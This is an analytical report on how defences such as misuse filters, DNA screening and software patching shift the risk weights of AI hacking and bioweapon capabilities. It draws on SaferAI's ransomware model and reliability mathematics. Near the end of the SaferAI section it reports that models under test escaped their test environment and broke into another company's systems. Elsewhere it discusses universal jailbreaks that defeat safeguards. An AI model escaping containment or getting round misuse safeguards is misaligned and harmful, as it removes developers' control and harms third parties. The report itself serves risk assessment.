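# How Defences and Safeguards Change the Risk Weights of AI Capabilities

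## How a capability gets a risk weight

A risk weight is a number that sets how much one ability of an AI system counts in a measure of how dangerous the system is. Researchers mostly test for dangerous abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a system either completes or fails. Cybench, a common hacking benchmark, has 40 tasks in the style of security competitions, and a system's score is the percentage it solves. Every task counts equally, so cracking an unusual cipher adds as much to the score as breaking into a web server, even if criminals break into web servers every day and almost never need to crack such a cipher.

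For the score to track danger, each task needs a suitable weight. One option is to weight a task by how much the skill behind it adds to the expected harm to society. A benchmark alone cannot supply that weight. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats capabilities as a proxy for risk that is easier to measure than risk itself and a better guide than the computing power used in training. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, which should then estimate the likelihood and size of the harm.

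A capability threshold is a point past which a developer must add protections or hold a model back. Risk weights don't set such a point, so two people could agree on every weight and still disagree about how high a total is acceptable.

### Pathways and expected harm

A capability is something an AI system can do, measured by how often the system succeeds at a defined kind of task. The task must be specific enough to measure, such as "exploiting known flaws in web software" rather than "being good at hacking".

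A harm pathway is a sequence of steps by which someone's use of an AI system could end in large-scale harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens an obstacle along such a pathway. An AI system may explain uranium enrichment very well, but the reader still has no centrifuges or fissile material. A pathway is live if it has a non-negligible chance of succeeding against the defences now in place.

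The expected harm of a pathway is the product of three quantities:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm of a success

The middle term is usually the hardest, because an attack has many steps. Steps combine in two basic ways. If an attacker must succeed at all of them, the chances multiply:

P(all succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten steps that each work 90% of the time give an attack that works only 35% of the time. If any one of several routes is enough, the attack fails only when every route fails:

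P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose an intruder can enter a company by tricking an employee, which works 30% of the time, or by exploiting a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. Both fail in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases, so the intruder gets in 44% of the time.

In the formula for necessary steps, each chance must be the chance that the step succeeds given that the earlier steps worked. The formula for alternative routes holds only if the routes fail independently. A company with a good security team probably both trains its staff and patches its software, so the true figure for such an intruder may be lower than 44%. In an in-between case, trying one route rules out the others. A thief who smuggles data out through a hidden network channel may not get a second try with a USB stick, in which case only the chosen route's chance counts.

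### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has turned these ideas into a procedure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes it in six steps. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. One of them, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, shows how the steps work.

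Murray and colleagues first choose which scenarios to study. They sort attacks by attacker, target and method, which gives 560 combinations for cyberattacks. They discard the implausible ones and keep those with real-world precedents in which AI seems likely to matter. In the ransomware scenario, a criminal group of about ten people with about $1 million in resources attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The group gets in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steals data, encrypts the company's files and demands a ransom.

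In the model, total harm is the product of four factors: the number of groups, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success, and the damage per success. The chance of success is broken down into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that hackers use. The model includes a step only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. Keeping long-term access to the victim's network is left out, for example, because a fast-moving group can finish without it. Narrow steps are easier to match to a benchmark, but a model made of them omits any attack route its makers did not think of.

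The third step is a baseline, meaning the risk if attackers had no useful AI. For the ransomware scenario the estimates are these:

| Step | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Find a target; prepare tools | 100% each | none |
| Get into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
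| Collect data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt files and disable recovery | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the best estimates gives each attempt a 6.4% chance of success. If 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year and each success causes about $0.8 million in damage, the expected harm is roughly $102 million a year.

Some of these inputs are rough estimates. To count the groups, Murray and colleagues start from a guess of 700 criminal affiliates and narrow it in stages by group size, victim type, extortion method and way of entry. The 200 attempts are a compromise between 150, which comes from an estimate of how much work ten people can do, and 350 and 400, which they reached by other arguments. To check the step probabilities, they replaced three of the twelve with false values and sent the set to an expert, who objected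 to all three. However, he knew in advance that some values might be false, which weakens the test.

In the fourth step, the analyst picks indicators, which are measurements of AI systems used as indirect evidence about each factor. SaferAI uses two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. SaferAI uses it for getting into the network, which takes much the same skill. But Murray and colleagues concede that neither benchmark really fits spreading through a network or negotiating a ransom, and they use Cybench for both because it is the less bad option.

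The fifth step uses judgement to connect the indicators to the factors. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had already tried this with Cybench. Experts estimate the chance that attackers get through a particular step if they have an AI system that can reliably solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model to simulate five different experts, and it ran the same simulation on the ransomware scenario for comparison. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates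 of quantities such as the number of attackers were often much lower, by as much as 70%.

The simulated experts' estimates show why two capabilities can get very different weights. They put the chance of getting into the network at about 66% with the best AI of October 2025, and at about 77% with an AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. The figures for spreading to other machines were 70% and 71%. They saw little difference there because a well-segmented network stops an intruder however clever the tools are.

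Finally, the analyst combines the estimates. Murray and colleagues fit a probability curve to each one. A computer then draws a value from every curve, multiplies the values and repeats this 100,000 times to get a range of totals rather than a single number. With the best AI of October 2025 and the simulated experts' answers, the most likely total is about $103 million a year, but the middle 90% of draws run from about $9 million to $1.7 billion. The human experts expected AI to add far more. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, which seems right. The AI in these estimates is also out of date. The best BountyBench result Murray and colleagues had was 12.5%. According to CSIS, in July 2026 models under test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

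### Three meanings of "weight"

SaferAI's procedure estimates harm. Turning that estimate into a weight also requires deciding what "weight" means, because people use the word for at least three different things.

The share of harm that passes through a capability is the fraction of expected harm that comes from pathways that involve the capability. The marginal effect is the extra expected harm from a small rise in the capability, with everything else held constant. Bottleneck status is a label for the step that holds attackers back most, though definitions of a bottleneck differ. Rodriguez and colleagues, whose work Murray and colleagues discuss, use the term for any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources, while SaferAI prefers to look for steps with a low chance of success.

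The three can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Attackers make 100 ransomware attempts a year. In each, they must choose a target (which always works), exploit a flaw (50%) and reach the victim's isolated backups (10%). A success costs $1 million, so expected harm is 100 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $1 million = $5 million. Other criminals also choose targets, but then log in with stolen passwords and only copy data. They make 100 attempts, succeed in 5% of them and cause $1 million in damage each time, which adds another $5 million.

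If an AI system's score on each skill rises by ten points, its success at choosing targets doesn't change, because it already succeeds every time. Its chance of exploiting a flaw rises from 50% to 60%. Its chance of reaching the backups rises only from 10% to 11%, because their protection is mostly physical separation, which skill does little to overcome.

| Capability | Share of harm | Effect of ten more points | Bottleneck? |
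|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | 100% | $0 | No |
| Exploiting flaws | 50% | $1 million | No |
| Reaching isolated backups | 50% | $0.5 million | Yes |

Choosing targets accounts for the largest share of harm, and reaching backups is the bottleneck. However, an improvement in exploiting flaws would do the most damage.

From here on, "risk weight" means the marginal effect of improving a capability, because people mostly use capability scores to compare AI systems and want to know how much more harm the better one would bring. Dividing each risk weight by the sum of all of them gives relative weights, which add up to one. In the invented case, the relative weights are 0 for choosing targets, two thirds for exploiting flaws and one third for reaching backups.

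A risk weight depends partly on how much expected harm rises when a step becomes more likely to succeed. In a chain of necessary steps, raising one step's chance of success from p by a small amount Δp raises expected harm by the fraction Δp/p, so an extra percentage point adds more harm at a hard step than at an easy one. In SaferAI's baseline, an extra point on running malicious code (50%) adds about $2 million a year, while one on collecting data (90%) adds about $1.1 million. The weight also depends on how much the step's chance of success rises when the AI system gets better at the related task. It is the product of these two factors, summed over every step the capability helps with, plus the capability's effect on the number of attempts and the damage per success. A bottleneck can therefore have a low weight if AI barely raises its chance of success, even if the step is very hard.

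Marginal effects are accurate for small changes but can mislead badly for large ones. If AI doubled both chances in the invented ransomware attack, to 100% and 20%, the harm from that pathway would rise by $15 million. Adding the two marginal effects predicts a rise of only $10 million, because it ignores how the improvements multiply each other. A marginal effect can also be close to zero just below the level at which a capability suddenly becomes useful. A risk weight is therefore reliable only near the point where an analyst estimated it, and should not be used to make forecasts about much stronger systems.

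The percentages in SaferAI's cyber report show how much each factor contributed to the change in harm between a world without AI and a world with it. Murray and colleagues calculate these shares using Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. In their model, each factor's share depends on the ratio by which AI has raised or lowered it. The shares look like risk weights, but they describe a change that has already happened. A step whose chance of success AI has raised to 100% can account for a large share of the past increase in harm and still have a risk weight of zero.

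### Drift, corrections and defences

A risk weight can change because the world has changed (drift) or because the old estimate was wrong (correction). The two are easy to confuse, as ransom payments show. Murray and colleagues cite surveys by the security company Sophos in which the average payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. If victims did pay half as much, any weight that depends on the damage per attack has drifted. But Murray and colleagues also cite averages from other companies, for 2024 and early 2025, that range from about $550,000 to $2.73 million. An analyst who switched from one company's figure to another's could change the weight just as much, even if criminals and victims were behaving as before.

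One way to separate correction from drift is to re-estimate the old weight with today's knowledge. Suppose the weight was 10 in January and is 6 in December, but December's evidence implies that January's weight should have been 8. Then the fall from 10 to 8 is correction and the fall from 8 to 6 is drift. The analyst also has to assume the same AI system in both estimates, because progress at one step can by itself raise the weight of a capability that matters at another.

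Defences are one source of drift. A safeguard is a barrier that an AI developer puts on its own model, such as a misuse filter, an identity check or account monitoring. Defender adaptation happens outside the model, as when likely victims patch their software or companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders. A safeguard affects only people who use that developer's model, and how much it affects them depends on the release condition, meaning the terms on which people can use the model: inside the company only, for vetted users, through a public interface, or as a download of the trained model's parameters. A patched server resists all attackers, including those who use no AI. Attackers respond to defences by substitution, which means moving to another route, target or tool when a defence makes the first one harder.

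SaferAI's cyber models do not account for changes in safeguards or in how defenders react. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, reasoning that determined users can still get around most safeguards. They leave out defenders' reactions because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Later versions could include both, and for safeguards they suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access.

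The model is also static, so attackers and defenders cannot respond to each other during the year it covers. Murray and colleagues chose a static model because models that follow a system through time need many more parameters, most of which nobody has observed. They judged it good enough given the scarce data and one-year horizon. Any weights an analyst derives from the model therefore apply to the date of its inputs. An analyst who keeps them after that date is using fixed weights, while one who estimates them again for today's defences is using current weights.

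## How a defence changes the weights along a pathway

A defence lowers the expected harm of a pathway by changing at least one of the three quantities in the formula: attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, or the harm of a success. If it reduces the number of attempts or the harm of a success, every skill that helps an attack succeed loses risk weight in the same proportion. A defence that lowers the chance of success can instead make one skill nearly useless to attackers and another more valuable than before.

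### What a defence acts on

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences by where they interrupt the path from an AI system to damage. Someone develops a system, it spreads to users, a user does something harmful with it, and this causes an initial harm and then a wider impact. Safeguards such as refusal training act on development and spread. The paper calls measures that act later "adaptation" and divides them into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance reduces harmful use, defence reduces the initial harm once someone has made an attempt, and remedy reduces the impact afterwards.

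The running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to trick a particular person. The criminal wants to steal documents from an arms manufacturer and sell them to a foreign state. The company can hide its employees' contact details (avoidance), train them to spot such emails (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers to mislead the buyer (remedy). Avoidance can also work through the threat of punishment.

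Defences act in four main ways, which fit into this scheme as follows:

| Effect of the defence | Term it changes | Place in the scheme | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step fails more often | Chance of success | Defence | Anti-phishing training |
| A step takes longer | Chance of success, sometimes attempts per year | Avoidance or defence | A colleague must approve access to sensitive files |
| Arrest becomes more likely | Attempts per year | Avoidance | Police cooperation across borders |
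| A success does less damage | Harm of a success | Remedy | False documents on the server |

Delay is the least obvious of these, because a slower attack can still succeed. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) model the chance of success as depending on how long an attacker works. They average that chance over how long different attackers are willing to spend, then multiply by the number of attempts and the damage per success. A safeguard that takes up attackers' time leaves them less of it for the attack itself.

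Suppose half of all attackers give up after one month and half after three. One month of work gives a 10% chance of success, two months 25% and three months 40%, so the average chance across attackers is 25%. Now suppose a misuse filter makes every attacker lose a month to trial and error. Those who give up after one month have no chance of success, and the rest get two useful months instead of three. The average falls to 12.5%, even though the filter hasn't made any step impossible. A group that can only work on one attack at a time will also make fewer attempts per year.

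Clymer and colleagues keep the number of attempts fixed, so in their model, measures taken outside the AI system lower either the chance of success or the damage. The threat of prison deters people from trying, so an analyst who wants to include it has to let the number of attempts vary too. Arrests also stop some attacks partway, which lowers the chance of success, so the analyst could easily count the same police work twice.

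Defences that reduce attempts or damage don't change the relative weights within a pathway, but they can change them between pathways. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public access to an AI model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. About 73% of this comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware. In a scenario where defenders' own use of AI prevents three quarters of the harm from these cruder crimes, the total falls to about $30.7 billion. The harm from more skilled attackers stays at $18.25 billion, so the cruder crimes' share falls to about 40%. The dollar figures are weak, since Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and describe the dominance of cruder crimes as a modelling choice. But any defence that reduces the harm from some pathways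 and not others will shift the weights between them.

AI can also raise the number of attempts or the damage directly. In the nine cyber models of Murray and colleagues, all four factors contribute to the added harm, and none is the main contributor. Defences also affect the weights of capabilities that work this way. An AI system that lets a gang run twice as many attacks adds less harm if most of the extra attacks fail.

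### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An attack succeeds if the attackers manage X and then either Y or Z. X could be getting into a company's network, Y exploiting a flaw in its customer database, and Z tricking an administrator into handing over the same data. Skill X works half the time, Y 40% of the time and Z 10% of the time. Attackers who fail at Y go on to try Z. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is:

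P = 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.23

The number of attempts and the damage per success stay constant throughout, so expected harm rises and falls with P.

Birnbaum importance, a measure from reliability engineering, works as a risk weight here. *Marginal and joint reliability importance based on survival signature* (Eryilmaz, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi, 2017) defines it as the chance that a system works if a given part works, minus the chance that the system works if that part fails. Here the system is the attack and the parts are the attackers' skills. If Y always worked, the attack would succeed 50% of the time. If Y never worked, attackers would depend on Z and succeed 5% of the time. The weight of Y is therefore 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.46 for X and 0.30 for Z.

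Security researchers have used Birnbaum importance for a different purpose, to prioritise defences. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey, describes how analysts can do this with the diagrams of attacks and countermeasures that Roy, Kim and Trivedi proposed in 2010.

Now the company installs a defence that blocks nine in ten attempts at Y, however skilled the attacker. Y now works only 4% of the time:

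P = 0.5 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.9) = 0.068

| Skill | Weight before | Relative weight before | Weight after | Relative weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.46 | 38.0% | 0.136 | 20.6% |
| Y | 0.45 | 37.2% | 0.045 | 6.8% |
| Z | 0.30 | 24.8% | 0.48 | 72.6% |

The defence cut the total risk by 70%, but the weight of Z rose from 0.30 to 0.48. Z matters only when Y fails, which used to happen in 60% of cases and now happens in 96%, so Z, once a fallback, is now almost the only way to succeed. These attackers haven't changed their plans, since they always tried Z after failing at Y. Real attackers may also change their route in response to a defence, which would move the weights further.

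Two new AI models might each raise attackers' success by 0.2, one at Y and the other at Z. Before the defence, the model that helps with Y is more dangerous, because it adds 0.09 to the chance of a successful attack and the other adds 0.06. After the defence, the model that helps with Y adds only 0.009 and the model that helps with Z adds 0.096, so the model that helps with Z is now more dangerous, even though neither model has changed.

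A risk weight usually holds only for small changes, but these four figures are exact. In a formula like this one, the importance of a part does not depend on how reliable that part already is, as *Subsignatures of systems* (2012) explains for reliability in general. An analyst can therefore multiply the weight by a rise of any size, as long as only one skill changes. If a single model raised both Y and Z by 0.2 before the defence, adding the two effects would predict a rise of 0.15. The true rise is 0.13, because some attacks would succeed by either route and the sum counts them twice.

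A defence that blocks just one in four attempts at Y is enough to reverse the ranking. If the defence blocks a share b of attempts at Y, the weight of Y is 0.45 × (1 − b) and the weight of Z is 0.30 + 0.2 × b. The two are equal when b is about 0.23. This threshold is low because the two skills started with fairly similar weights. If Y had started with a much larger weight than Z, only a stronger defence would have put Z ahead.

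### How the assumptions affect the result

The example assumes that the defence blocks nine in ten attempts regardless of skill. An identity check may work like this, since skill at hacking databases doesn't help anyone pass it. Other defences make the task harder. Suppose the company removes the easy flaws from its database, so that success at Y again falls from 0.4 to 0.04, but each further point of success at Y counts in full. The total risk is still 0.068, but Y keeps its old weight of 0.45. Its relative weight rises from 37% to 42%, while X has 13% and Z has 45%. The model that helps with Y now adds 0.09 and the model that helps with Z adds 0.096, so the ranking reverses, but only narrowly.

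Two defences can therefore reduce risk by the same amount but leave very different weights. To tell them apart, an analyst needs to know how well each defence works against a more skilled attacker, which can't be determined from success rates measured at one level of skill.

The example also assumes that a defence against Y does not affect Z. Eryilmaz and colleagues warn that engineers often assume such independence for mathematical convenience. If the company also trains its administrators, and this blocks half of all attempts at Z, the total risk falls to 0.044 and the weight of Z falls from 0.30 to 0.24. Z's absolute weight therefore no longer rises, but Z still has about 64% of the relative weight, and the model that helps with Z is still more dangerous.

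That rise also depends on attackers trying both routes. If each attacker commits to one route at the start and can't go back, blocking Y doesn't raise the weight of Z until some attackers switch. The relative weight of Z would still go up, because the weights of X and Y would fall.

### General rules

Eryilmaz and colleagues call two parts of a system complements if each matters more when the other works, and substitutes if each matters less. X and Y are complements, since getting into the network is more useful to someone who can then open the database. Y and Z are substitutes. Dewan and Jain, in *Joint reliability importance of series-parallel systems*, prove that in any system like this one, made of necessary parts and groups of alternatives, two parts are substitutes only if they belong to the same group of alternatives. Their proof assumes that the parts are independent.

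**By making one step of a chain fail more often, a defence lowers the weights of that step's complements (the other steps in the chain) and raises the weights of its substitutes (the alternatives to it).** The defended skill's own weight depends on how the defence works. If the defence blocks a fixed share of attempts, that weight falls by the same share. If it makes the task harder but improvements in the skill still count in full, the skill keeps its weight while the other steps lose some of theirs, so it becomes more important relative to them. This agrees with the standard result, illustrated in *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021), that the least reliable part in a chain of necessary parts has the highest importance.

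In biological weapons, a complement's weight can fall very low. Anterola and colleagues describe an attack with six stages, some of which need mostly information and some mostly materials and practical laboratory skill. While the practical stages almost always fail, even a very large improvement in planning adds little risk. Anterola and colleagues call this reassurance a "monitored, time-limited assumption". If the chance of getting through the practical stages rose from 1% to 10%, the weight of planning would rise tenfold, even if no AI system got better at planning. They cite AI tools for laboratory automation as a reason to expect some increase in that chance, although none of the work they cite demonstrates a complete attack.

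They also warn against treating each stage as a single obstacle when attackers have several ways past it. Someone who can't order synthetic DNA might look for a natural sample instead. A model with only one route would leave out any weight that a defence shifts to the alternatives.

Expert forecasts give a rough idea of how large such a change could be. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median forecast was 0.3% at baseline and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, the forecast fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models closed and protected them against misuse, and the law also required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

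DNA screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, so the defences cut the added risk of this AI capability by somewhat less than the 90% implied by a fall from 0.95 points to 0.1. If the risk with the defences but without the AI capability were 0.2%, the capability would still add 0.2 points and the cut would be nearer 80%. The forecasts also combine two defences, so these figures don't show how much each contributes.

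**A defence that cuts the risk from every pathway by the same proportion leaves all relative weights unchanged.** If the company in the worked example blocks nine in ten attempts at X, the total risk falls to 0.023 and the weights fall to 0.046, 0.045 and 0.030, which are still 38%, 37% and 25% of their sum. Such a defence is very useful, but it gives no reason to change the ranking of two AI models. If another pathway doesn't need X, however, the skills on that pathway gain relative weight.

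An analyst can also assume by accident that restricting access leaves the relative weights unchanged. In their basic model, Anterola and colleagues multiply all AI-enabled harm by a single number for each release condition, which is 1 for public access and lower for more restricted access. Because that number is the same for every pathway, a change in who can use a model can never alter the relative weights. Their fuller formula has a separate multiplier for each pathway, which is better for estimating weights because an identity check probably deters a petty fraudster more than it deters a state.

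### The skill of defeating a defence

**A defence can also give weight to the skill of defeating it, which previously had none.** In an example from Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, an attacker who wants to steal user data can get the login details by blackmail, phishing or either of two kinds of software flaw. Regular software updates close off both kinds of flaw. The attacker can disable the updates, and so make the flaws usable again, by hijacking the system that translates internet names into addresses. If there were no updates to disable, the hijacking would not help the attacker steal the data.

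If nobody installed updates, the hijack would achieve nothing and its weight would be zero. Adding a skill D to the worked example shows how much weight such a skill can gain. D is the ability to switch off the defence that blocks nine in ten attempts at Y. Suppose attackers can't yet do this at all. If they always could, the chance of a successful attack would rise from 0.068 back to 0.23, so the weight of D is 0.162, more than that of X or Y. The relative weights are then about 58% for Z, 20% for D, 17% for X and 5% for Y.

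An analyst who re-estimated only the weights of X, Y and Z would miss a fifth of the total. After a new defence, analysts therefore also need to check whether the list of skills is still complete. This is harder than re-estimating a weight, because a new skill needs its own test tasks, and a benchmark that predates the defence probably doesn't include any.

### Which pathways are still live

A live pathway must have a non-negligible chance of success against today's defences. A route that works every week clearly meets this requirement, but two kinds of pathway are harder to classify.

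A pathway that a defence blocks completely today stays live if the defence is likely enough to lapse that attackers have a real chance of success. Read literally, the definition excludes such a pathway, but the weights should reflect that a defence that sometimes fails protects less than one that never does. Suppose the company's defence blocks every attempt at Y for nine tenths of the year and is down for the rest, with attacks spread evenly over time. The average chance of success is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.23 = 0.068, and the average weights are 0.136, 0.045 and 0.48. A defence that is always running but lets one attempt in ten through gives the same figures, so it makes sense to count a defence's lapses when judging how much it blocks.

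The length of the lapse also matters. Clymer and colleagues simulated what happens when someone finds a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets an AI model to answer almost any request it should refuse. Risk rose quickly and then levelled off at a higher value. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the level they had set as acceptable, because the simulated attackers were novices who need a long time to do large-scale harm. A developer that can respond within a month would have time to fix the problem or restrict access, but not if the attack took only a few days.

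The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how often people attempt attacks, which may be too optimistic. If attackers wait for the defence to lapse and then attack more often, the yearly average understates the risk, and the pathway deserves more weight than the simple calculation gives it. For a defence that could fail suddenly, it would be sensible to estimate a second set of weights for the period after it fails.

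The other hard case is a pathway that nobody has ever tried. Anterola and colleagues describe the rate of sophisticated biological attacks in modern times as effectively zero. If an analyst enters zero for attempts per year, expected harm is zero whatever the chance of success, and any skill that only helps an attack succeed gets zero weight. But whether a pathway is live depends on how likely an attempt would be to succeed, and a lack of attempts is weak evidence about that.

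Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of recent biological attacks only sets an upper limit on their rate. It doesn't mean that the future rate is zero. Suppose nobody has tried a certain kind of attack in 50 years. If the true rate were one attempt every 17 years, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. For an attack that could kill millions of people, even a much lower rate would matter.

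AI could also prompt the first attempts. Suppose a hypothetical attack has an expected 0.01 attempts per year, a 5% chance of success and would cause $100 billion in damage if it succeeded. The expected harm is $50 million a year. An AI model that raises the chance of success to 6% adds $10 million a year. If the model also doubles the number of attempts by convincing more people that the attack is feasible, the total increase is $70 million a year. Most of that increase comes from the extra attempts, and no benchmark measures how would-be attackers react.

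An assessment should therefore include a feasible but untried pathway and give its weights a wide range. Anterola and colleagues concede that no data could confirm such estimates, because the attacks have never happened. That is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, including the zero that leaving the pathway out would assign to each of its weights.

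## How software patching changes the weight of hacking capabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets an attacker get past its security. An exploit is code that uses one or more vulnerabilities, and a patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability. A flaw is called a zero-day if attackers use it before a patch exists, and an n-day if the first attack comes after the patch, where n is the number of days since the patch came out.

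Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the research centre GovAI, define "zero-day" more narrowly than this report does. They call a flaw a zero-day only while the vendor doesn't know about it. Once the vendor knows, they call it an n-day, even if it hasn't been fixed, but in this report it is still a zero-day until there is a fix.

### What a patch gives to attackers

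A patch protects a machine only after someone installs it, so an exploit loses its value gradually after the vendor releases the fix. A hospital that has to test every update on its scanners before installing it may stay vulnerable for weeks.

Releasing the patch also helps attackers. They can compare the program before and after the update, and the code that changed shows them where the flaw was. They need to study only a few functions instead of searching millions of lines. They still have to work out how to trigger the flaw, write an exploit and reach machines before the owners update them.

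An attacker can start by finding a new flaw or by working back from a patch to the flaw it fixes. Either skill can replace the other, and being able to write a reliable exploit makes both more useful. When owners install patches faster, working back from a patch fails more often, so that skill carries less risk weight and finding new flaws carries relatively more.

Attackers can exploit the same flaw before and after its patch is released. In 2025, at least two groups used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, before the patch came out in July. Three more used it afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

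### How fast attackers and defenders move

Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, tracks the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* gives 63 days for 2018, −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025. A negative number means that attacks began, on average, before the patch was released. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 days for 2023, but it gives the 63-day figure for 2018–19 rather than 2018 alone.

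AI probably explains little of this fall, most of which happened before 2024. Kutscher (2026), who runs Mandiant's consulting business, wrote in a blog post announcing the 2026 report that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures.

Some of the fall may come from the way Mandiant calculates the average. The 5-day figure leaves out 15 flaws that attackers were unusually slow to use. According to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, including them raises the average to 47 days, longer than the 32 days for 2021–22. Recent years also look faster than they will in hindsight, because a flaw from 2025 that attackers first use in 2027 can't be in the 2025 average yet. But some attacks probably started earlier than the data imply. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, an article on the 2023 data, notes that victims often don't disclose when an attack began,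 or give only the month or quarter.

The average also mixes zero-days with n-days, so it can fall even if attackers get no faster. Suppose attackers use seven zero-days 20 days before the patch and three n-days 40 days after it. The average is −2 days. If they use eight zero-days and two n-days the next year, with the same timing, it drops to −8. Zero-days did rise from 62% of the exploited flaws in 2021–22 to 70% in 2023. But Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), who track zero-days at Google, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so the number has not risen steadily.

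The n-days alone are a better guide to how much weight to give the ability to work back from patches to exploits. Mandiant's 2023 data include 41 n-days. Attackers exploited 5% of them within a day of disclosure and 29% within a week. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that attackers were most likely to strike within a month of the patch and had exploited nearly all of these flaws within six months.

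Attackers sometimes take months to use a flaw even after a working exploit is available. In 2023 they used a flaw in WooPayments, a payment plugin for online shops, one day after someone published a working exploit. With a flaw in Fortinet's network devices, they took almost three months after an exploit was published, apparently because that flaw was harder to turn into a profitable attack. An AI system that only writes exploits would have made less difference in the Fortinet case.

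Defenders have become slower to patch software. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives figures from the latest yearly report on data breaches by Verizon, an American telecoms company. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations had fully fixed 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. One likely reason is that the median organisation had about 50% more critical vulnerabilities to deal with, according to CIS's *Security Stagflation*.

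The true median repair time may be longer than 43 days. That figure probably covers only completed repairs, because if organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, the median across all of them would fall among those not fully fixed. Some of the data also came from Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners (Tenable, *Vulnerability Watch*, 2026), and organisations that pay for a scanner probably patch faster than those that don't.

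The 50-day difference between the two series does not show how long a typical machine is open to attack. Mandiant measures the time until the first known attack anywhere in the world, which may have hit only one target, such as an embassy. Verizon's figure covers ordinary organisations, most of which that first attacker never targeted. Mandiant also counts only flaws that attackers used. Most flaws are never attacked, which is why some security teams use exploit prediction scores to decide what to patch first.

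### The exposure window

A simple model shows how patching speed affects the weights. Suppose half of all vulnerable machines get the patch within m days, half of the rest get it in the next m days, and so on. The share still open t days after the patch comes out is:

share still open = 2^(−t/m)

An exploit that is ready on day T works on each machine from then until the owner installs the patch. Averaged over all machines, including those that already have the patch by day T, this gives:

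days of exposure = 1.44 × m × 2^(−T/m)

A zero-day gives the attacker the full 1.44 × m days, plus every day of use before the patch is released. The table shows the result for Verizon's two medians and for a much shorter one.

| Median time to patch | Exploit ready 30 days after the patch | Exploit ready 5 days after the patch | Zero-day in use 7 days before the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 38 days | 57 days | 69 days |
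| 32 days | 24 days | 41 days | 53 days |
| 5 days | 0.1 days | 3.6 days | 14 days |

When the median time to install a patch is 43 days, an exploit that takes 30 days to build from the patch gives attackers 55% as much exposure as the zero-day. When the median is 5 days, it gives them less than 1%. Faster patching also reduces the zero-day's exposure, but not below the seven days before the patch is released.

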